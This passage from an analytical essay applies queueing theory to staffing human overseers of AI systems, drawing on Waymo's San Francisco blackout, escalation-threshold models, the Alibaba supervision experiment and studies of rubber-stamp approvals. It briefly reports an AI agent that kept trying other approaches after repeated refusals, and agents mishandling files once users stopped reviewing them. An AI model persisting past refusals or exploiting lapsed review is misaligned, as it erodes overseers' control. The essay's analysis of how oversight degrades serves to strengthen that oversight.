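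Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, instead requires each truck to remain safe if no one answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is the same principle as Besanson's automatic refusal, but a truck that has pulled over is out of service, so Aurora makes fewer deliveries when it has too few overseers.

Tesla's overseers watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. As a last resort, they can drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training. Moving a car remotely takes a person's full attention until the car is out of the way, so even a few such cases could add noticeably to a small team's load.

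May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, plus half an hour for lunch. On its main shift, from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., breaks take up 16% of the time, and someone else has to cover those minutes.

According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, and have since loosened the requirement. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles would have needed about 1,000 people on duty. A fixed ratio may make sense when people watch the cars continuously, because each person can follow only a limited number of screens. For people who only answer requests, it has the same faults as a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio.

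### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an overseer's confirmation that it is safe before they go. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the transcript of a hearing three weeks later, records that Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

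In a filing of 30 January, Waymo (2026) gave the commission a timeline. Some signals were out by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. the company began to recall some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers began to slow. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

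Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published within days of the event, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It attributes the delays to a backlog created by "a concentrated spike" in requests. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to go and get it.

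The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) described this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once. Some stops also had other causes, such as traffic jams. Waymo had initially refused to release the number. Its representative cited trade secrets at the January hearing, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

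According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. There were at least 63 manual retrievals, and emergency workers moved at least two cars themselves. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported testimony that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, which suggests the two queues shared some staff.

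Outside experts suspected this before Waymo published its figures. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, including a loss of mobile communications and cars that rejected the advice they received. Smith also pointed to an industry-wide weakness in sorting and assigning requests when they exceed the capacity to answer them. Waymo's own account fits this last explanation best, because the company describes slow answers rather than lost connections or rejected advice.

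### Why a larger safety factor would not have been enough

Waymo has not published the number of requests, so this is only an illustration. Take the hypothetical load of 62 and suppose that in the hour after 5 p.m. the cars reached dark signals 2,000 times, asked for confirmation each time, and needed a minute of a person's time per answer. The figure of 2,000 is a plausible order of magnitude, given 7,000 crossings in the day. The extra load would be 33, for a total of 95, and 70 people could not keep up.

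If requests came independently, the number of busy people in the infinite-server model would have a standard deviation of about 8. An increase of 33 is more than four standard deviations, so chance alone would almost never produce it, let alone sustain it for an hour. Requests during the blackout were not independent, because hundreds of cars faced the same problem at once.

Answering the surge as promptly as usual would take 106 people. On an ordinary day, that team would have a β of about 5.5 and would be busy only 59% of the time. The company would be paying for 50% more people every hour of the year to cover a few hours of blackout.

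Fleet growth makes this worse. If the fleet were 20,000 and the same share of it ran into the blackout, the extra load would be 222. The team would need about 662 people, which would give it a β of 12 on an ordinary day. No fixed β is enough, because the surge grows in proportion to the fleet. Local fleets are already larger than in December. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites September estimates by Bloomberg of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

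The blackout also removed two of the mechanisms that normally keep a queue short. First, most requests ordinarily resolve themselves, but at the dark signals the cars waited until someone answered. Second, a blocked car sends no new requests of its own, but it can block other Waymos, which may then need help too. A long queue could therefore generate further requests. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from that evening.

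The order in which people answer requests matters more than usual here. Answering in order of arrival is fair when every wait does the same harm, but in a traffic jam, answering the car at the front may free several others, while answering one in the middle frees none. Smith argues that it is hard to prioritize the front car in a system that treats each car as independent.

Serving every city from one pool also has a disadvantage, because a backlog in San Francisco can delay a car in Phoenix unless the company reserves some staff for requests from other cities.

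### What Waymo changed

Most of the changes Waymo announced reduce the number of requests or help the company react faster. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context at dark signals, so they send fewer requests. In the illustration, cutting the confirmation requests by nine-tenths would reduce the load from 95 to about 65, which 70 people could handle.

Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in this type of request. At the start of the illustrated surge, the backlog would grow by about 25 requests a minute, assuming that ordinary requests also take a minute each. Ten more people on duty would only slow that growth to 15 a minute. Noticing the surge within minutes and taking cars off the road before hundreds are waiting would help much more. On the day itself, Waymo suspended the service almost an hour after requests rose. A Waymo manager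 told the supervisors that the company had not cut trips short at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

According to SFCTA, Waymo has also introduced a system for deciding which problems to deal with first and more training for emergency hotline staff. But its representatives declined to say when it would expand its capacity to respond. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, said Waymo needed more staff and the ability to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies".

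Such a reserve is cheaper than a permanently larger team. Under the payroll assumptions used earlier, keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 390 employees, so about 320 are off duty at any moment. The illustrated surge would need 36 of them, but they would have to log in within minutes and hold the right certification.

Reducing confirmation requests may also make the cars less safe. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and the company describes this as a useful extra layer of safety. Markey asked how often a person's input changes what a car does. Waymo withheld both that figure and the request rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the checks at dark signals provided.

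## When workload changes what is asked and how well it is answered

Waymo reduced the load on its overseers by changing when its cars ask for confirmation. So an organisation can influence the request rate, and busy people can change how long they spend on an answer and how carefully they check it. The square-root rule assumes all of these are fixed. If they change with congestion, a team can keep its queue short by seeing fewer cases or judging them less carefully, and you can't tell from its waiting times that this has happened.

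### Escalation thresholds that rise with the backlog

In the model of *Operating Imperfect AI*, an AI system gives each incoming task a risk score x between 0 and 1. It either completes the task itself or sends it to a team of experts. The best choice depends on x, the number q of tasks the experts are working on or have waiting, and the system's reliability state θ, which switches randomly between a normal state and worse ones.

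If the AI system completes the task, the expected cost of its errors is c(x, θ). Sending the task to an expert costs a fixed fee c_h and delays other tasks. Let V(q, θ) be the lowest expected total of all future costs, with later costs discounted. The system should send the task to an expert when

$$c(x,\theta)\;\ge\;c_h+V(q+1,\theta)-V(q,\theta).$$

The difference between the two values of V is the loss from adding one task to the queue. Since c rises with x, the best policy is to send experts every task that scores above a threshold and none below it.

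The threshold rises with the backlog because an extra task does more harm when the queue is long. The paper's proof assumes that the minimum of two convex functions is convex, which is not true in general, but the result is standard for queues with controlled admission.

When the AI system becomes less reliable, its errors do more harm, which favours sending more tasks to people. The experts can also expect a longer queue, however, which favours sending fewer. The paper shows that the threshold falls, but only by assuming that the first effect is always larger.

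Thresholds cannot make up for a team that is much too small. If the organisation forbids the AI system to complete tasks above a certain score, those tasks become a compulsory load for the experts. When the long-run average of that load exceeds the number of experts, no policy can respect the limit and keep the queue finite. If the average is lower, the queue can still become very long. For example, suppose 110 experts each take three minutes per task, and the compulsory load is normally 90 but doubles to 180 for a tenth of the time. The average is only 99, but an hour at the higher load adds 1,400 requests to the queue, which the team needs three and a half hours to clear once the load returns to normal.

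The paper also simulates ten tasks arriving each minute and five experts who each complete 1.2 a minute. The cost is 58.4 a minute with a fixed threshold and 26.1 with the moving one, a saving of 55%. But this saving comes from a badly chosen benchmark, because the fixed threshold was so high that the experts had on average only 0.22 tasks between them. With the same parameters, Erlang C gives a cost of about 23 a minute for a fixed threshold of 0.3, which is less than for the supposedly optimal policy.

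With the same parameters, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the tasks sent to experts by 44% and roughly doubles the cost of errors, because experts catch fewer of them. Waits get shorter, and the load in the team's log falls because the log contains only the requests that the system sent. A manager who calculates R from that log will conclude that the team is large enough. To avoid this, the system should also record the tasks it would have escalated if the experts had been free, and the manager should include them in the load.

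The load also depends on how well an AI system identifies its likely errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each review takes the same time, the first system creates 32% more load. At β = 1, if the second system creates a load of 100 and needs 110 overseers, the first needs 144.

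Cases that nobody reviews can generate requests later. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates AI agents that ask for help more often as unresolved problems accumulate in the software. Refusing a request may also lead to more requests. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals, and each new approach may need another decision.

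### Fast drafts and the cost of rework

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, count all the human time that a task takes after an AI system has drafted it. A person reviews the draft for v hours. With probability p an error escapes, and correcting it takes the same team another w hours on average. The handling time is therefore v + pw, and a team of s people can keep up only if

$$\lambda\,(v+pw)<s.$$

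In their illustration, a task takes one hour by hand. With AI assistance, reviewing the draft takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts contain an error that the review misses. Including corrections, the task takes 0.85 hours on average, which implies that each correction takes about 2 hours 20 minutes.

For a team of 110 that receives 100 tasks an hour, assistance lowers the load from 100 to 85. But drafts now take almost no time, so the organisation may start more tasks. At 130 an hour, the load is 110.5, which is more than 110 people can handle, and the queue grows without limit. A manager who counted only the reviews would calculate a load of 65 and expect the team to be 59% busy.

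Faster reviews can also overload the team. At 120 tasks an hour, the load is 102. Suppose people respond to the queue by halving the time they spend on each first review, and twice as many errors escape. Each task then takes 0.25 + 0.30 × 2.33 = 0.95 hours, and the load rises to 114, which is more than the team can handle.

AI assistance can let an overloaded team keep up with its work if it saves enough time in total. A team of 110 people could not handle 120 tasks an hour entirely by hand. Each assisted task saves 0.15 hours, so the team can keep up if it uses assistance for more than 56% of tasks.

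Rework also makes handling times vary more, because most tasks need only a short review and a few need hours of correction. Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as a single fast server, so this variation affects waits more than it would in a large pool. If one person receives a task every two hours on average, the mean wait is 33 minutes when they work by hand and 42 minutes with assistance, even though assistance reduces the work by 15%. In this example, assistance shortens the wait only if the person would be busy more than 76% of the time without it.

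Reviewers can also choose which drafts to check. In the model, they check a draft if its chance of containing an error exceeds a threshold, which rises with the harm done by delaying other tasks. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows that differ only in how often risky drafts occur. The threshold is 11% in the workflow with fewer risky drafts and 33% in the other, where reviewers therefore don't check a draft with a 25% chance of error.

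The seemingly opposite result, that people should see more cases when an AI system becomes less reliable, rests on different assumptions. Bartolucci and Vivo keep the risk estimates accurate and increase only the number of risky drafts, so the main effect is a more crowded queue. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, a given score comes to mean a greater risk, and the paper assumes that this outweighs the crowding. That assumption is least safe for a team already close to capacity.

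### Speed and error under load

Both models leave out fatigue. *Operating Imperfect AI* assumes that experts never make mistakes, and the reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model become less thorough only because they are short of time. Hospital records suggest that sustained load also changes how well people work.

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and over 17,000 patient transports at a US teaching hospital. Staff worked faster when they were busy. A 20% higher load shortened a transport by half a minute, and a 10% higher load shortened a surgery patient's stay by two days. But after a week at 1% above the average load, stays lengthened by almost six hours. A 10% rise in this accumulated overwork was associated with a 2% higher risk of death.

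A busy ward can shorten stays by discharging patients early, but a porter must complete each transport, so at least some of the extra speed was real. The evidence for a link with mortality is weaker, because it comes from observing patients rather than assigning them to busy and quiet periods.

*Past the Point of Speeding Up* also found that beyond a certain occupancy, staff can no longer compensate and stays lengthen again. Such a slowdown is dangerous for a team with a thin margin. With 110 people and a load of 100, a 10% rise in handling times uses up the entire surplus. People who handle several cases at once may slow down sooner. Emory Business reports that each additional patient per nurse slowed emergency-department service by 17%, compared with 1.4% for each additional patient per attending physician.

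Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, found that mortality began to rise at 92.5% occupancy. They used the records of 82,280 high-risk patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals, and allowed for the possibility that full departments send their healthier patients home early. About 17% of patients experienced occupancy above 92.5% during their first week, and it accounted for one in seven deaths among them.

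Patent examination is closer to an overseer's work, because examiners read a case and approve or reject it. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced the time allowed for each application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Experience should have made the same examiners better at the job, so this is good evidence that less time per case leads to easier approval.

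### Alibaba's experiment with supervised AI

The effect of human intervention has been easier to measure in customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI system that handled some of their standard chats, while they answered the rest themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

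In the standard chats, AI deployment shortened the average conversation by about 15% and lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The rate at which customers came back with the same problem did not change significantly.

Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 chats that the AI system had started to similar chats that people had handled throughout. The table shows the differences, with those in duration converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients into percentages.

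| How the chat reached a person | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| It never did | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

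Human intervention fully preserved quality when the problem was technical. It was much less effective once the customer was frustrated, partly because workers put in less effort. They sent 8.9 messages after taking over these chats, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations, and were less likely to seek information or propose solutions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters, because frustrated customers reached a worker late in the conversation. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall effects, because Alibaba randomised workers, not the timing of interventions. Workers may have stepped in early where they expected to succeed. Pay may also have contributed, since the company paid for standard chats by volume but paid a quality bonus for the others.

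The experiment does not test the effect of a heavier load either, because workers in both groups had about three chats open at a time. It does show that supervision can free some attention, since supervising workers switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and their ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points.

The saving in human work was limited, however. In 65% of the AI system's chats, a person took over and then contributed more than five rounds of messages on average. That averages 3.5 human rounds across all the AI system's chats, compared with 7.2 rounds in the average Taobao chat of any kind. This count excludes time spent monitoring.

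### Approval without attention

Approving a request takes only a click, so an overseer can respond promptly without judging it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Some cases involved both problems.

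A small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) is consistent with this. Only three of its 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that users may keep approving requests because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, so software that learns from those approvals may wrongly infer that they trust the agent.

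People who check the work can also miss errors. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often very confident after overlooking a defect that caused no visible failure. Seeing the agent fail seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. When one correct task came between the failure and the next hidden defect, they resolved 1 of 11.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight weakens the abilities it depends on. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice doing that work and lose track of what the agent is doing. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses where an agent needs a considered decision. They draw on earlier research into automation and do not test these measures.

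Idle time alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors had to review only five conversations a week, but they still found the work repetitive and doubted that it made a difference. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made the task more stimulating, but the doubts remained.

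Better tools have helped in other settings. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a redesigned prompt limited each lasting permission to a specific boundary, such as one folder. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the usual prompts. The permissions spared them later interruptions without giving the agent unlimited access. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for supervising several programming agents raised the average number of completed tickets from 4.19 to 5.69 out of 6, but participants did not feel significantly more successful at redirecting the agents.

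### The price of a utilization cap

A large pool that is 95% busy and answers most requests at once performs well by queueing standards, but it may be a mistake when requests need careful judgment. A person who is 95% busy with three-minute requests has an average of nine seconds between requests. The hospital and patent studies suggest that people under that pressure will work faster at first and make more errors later.

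The 92.5% figure from German hospitals measures occupied beds, not the share of time that staff are busy, so it does not transfer directly, but it does show when pooling helps. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that pooling nearby hospitals would prevent 34% of the deaths due to high occupancy, because fewer patients would encounter a full department. In the infinite-server model with an average occupancy of 85%, a 20-bed department exceeds 92.5% about a third of the time, and a 200-bed department about 12% of the time.

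Pooling keeps a team's workload close to its average, so it protects people only if that average is safe. With 380 people and a load of 361, about 70% of the time more than 92.5% of the team is busy. If judgment deteriorated at that level, the large pool's efficiency would keep the team in the dangerous range for most of the day.

The obvious reply is to add a cap. If c is the highest acceptable utilization, the team needs

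$$s=\max\!\left(R+\beta\sqrt R,\;\frac Rc\right).$$

The cap determines team size once R exceeds (βc/(1 − c))². With β = 1 and a cap of 85%, the threshold is a load of 32. The table also gives the number of AI agents per overseer, if each agent needs 45 seconds of attention an hour as before.

| Load | Overseers, β = 1 | Overseers with 85% cap | Extra people | Agents per overseer, no cap | Agents per overseer, 85% cap |
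|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| 100 | 110 | 118 | 8 | 73 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 1,032 | 1,177 | 145 | 78 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 11,765 | 1,665 | 79 | 68 |

Above a load of 32, staff grow in proportion to the load, so larger pools no longer need fewer people per agent. Merging ten pools with a load of 100 each would save 68 people without the cap but saves only three with it, all from rounding. Small teams still benefit from merging, though less than without the cap. Ten teams with a load of 10 each save 22 people instead of 30. Waits in the capped pools become very short as a by-product of staffing for judgment.

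The cap moves a growing team into the quality-driven regime. *Routing and Staffing when Servers are Strategic* (2014) reaches the same regime from a different assumption, that servers choose their own pace. The staffing level that minimizes cost is then no longer the square-root level, even if the costs of staff and waiting are both linear.

A single cap on utilization may not suit every team. Niggli reports in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* that a University of Basel study found smaller hospitals reach their capacity limit much earlier. The square-root rule already gives small teams a lower utilization, so a cap matters mainly for large ones.

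The value of the cap depends on how many errors it prevents. At a load of 100 with three-minute requests, it adds eight people to a team that answers 2,000 requests an hour. If it lowered the error rate by one percentage point, it would prevent 20 errors an hour, and the extra staff would be justified if preventing each error were worth more than 24 minutes of an overseer's time. The hospital, patent and customer-service studies do not show how much the cap would lower the error rate for people who oversee AI agents. An organisation could find out by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and comparing accuracy at different levels of utilization.

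Kuntz and colleagues found that bringing in staff only when occupancy reached the tipping point was 43% cheaper than permanent expansion for the same reduction in deaths. This approach works for a team whose utilization is usually below the tipping point, but a large pool that averages 95% would need the extra staff almost all the time.

If the problem is haste rather than fatigue, the team could use the eight extra people to spend longer on each request. At β = 1, a team of 118 can carry a load of 107.6, so each answer could take about 14 seconds more than the current three minutes. The cap would instead give people those 14 seconds as additional idle time between requests. Unlike the cap, longer answers keep the square-root margin, so merging teams still reduces the number of people needed.
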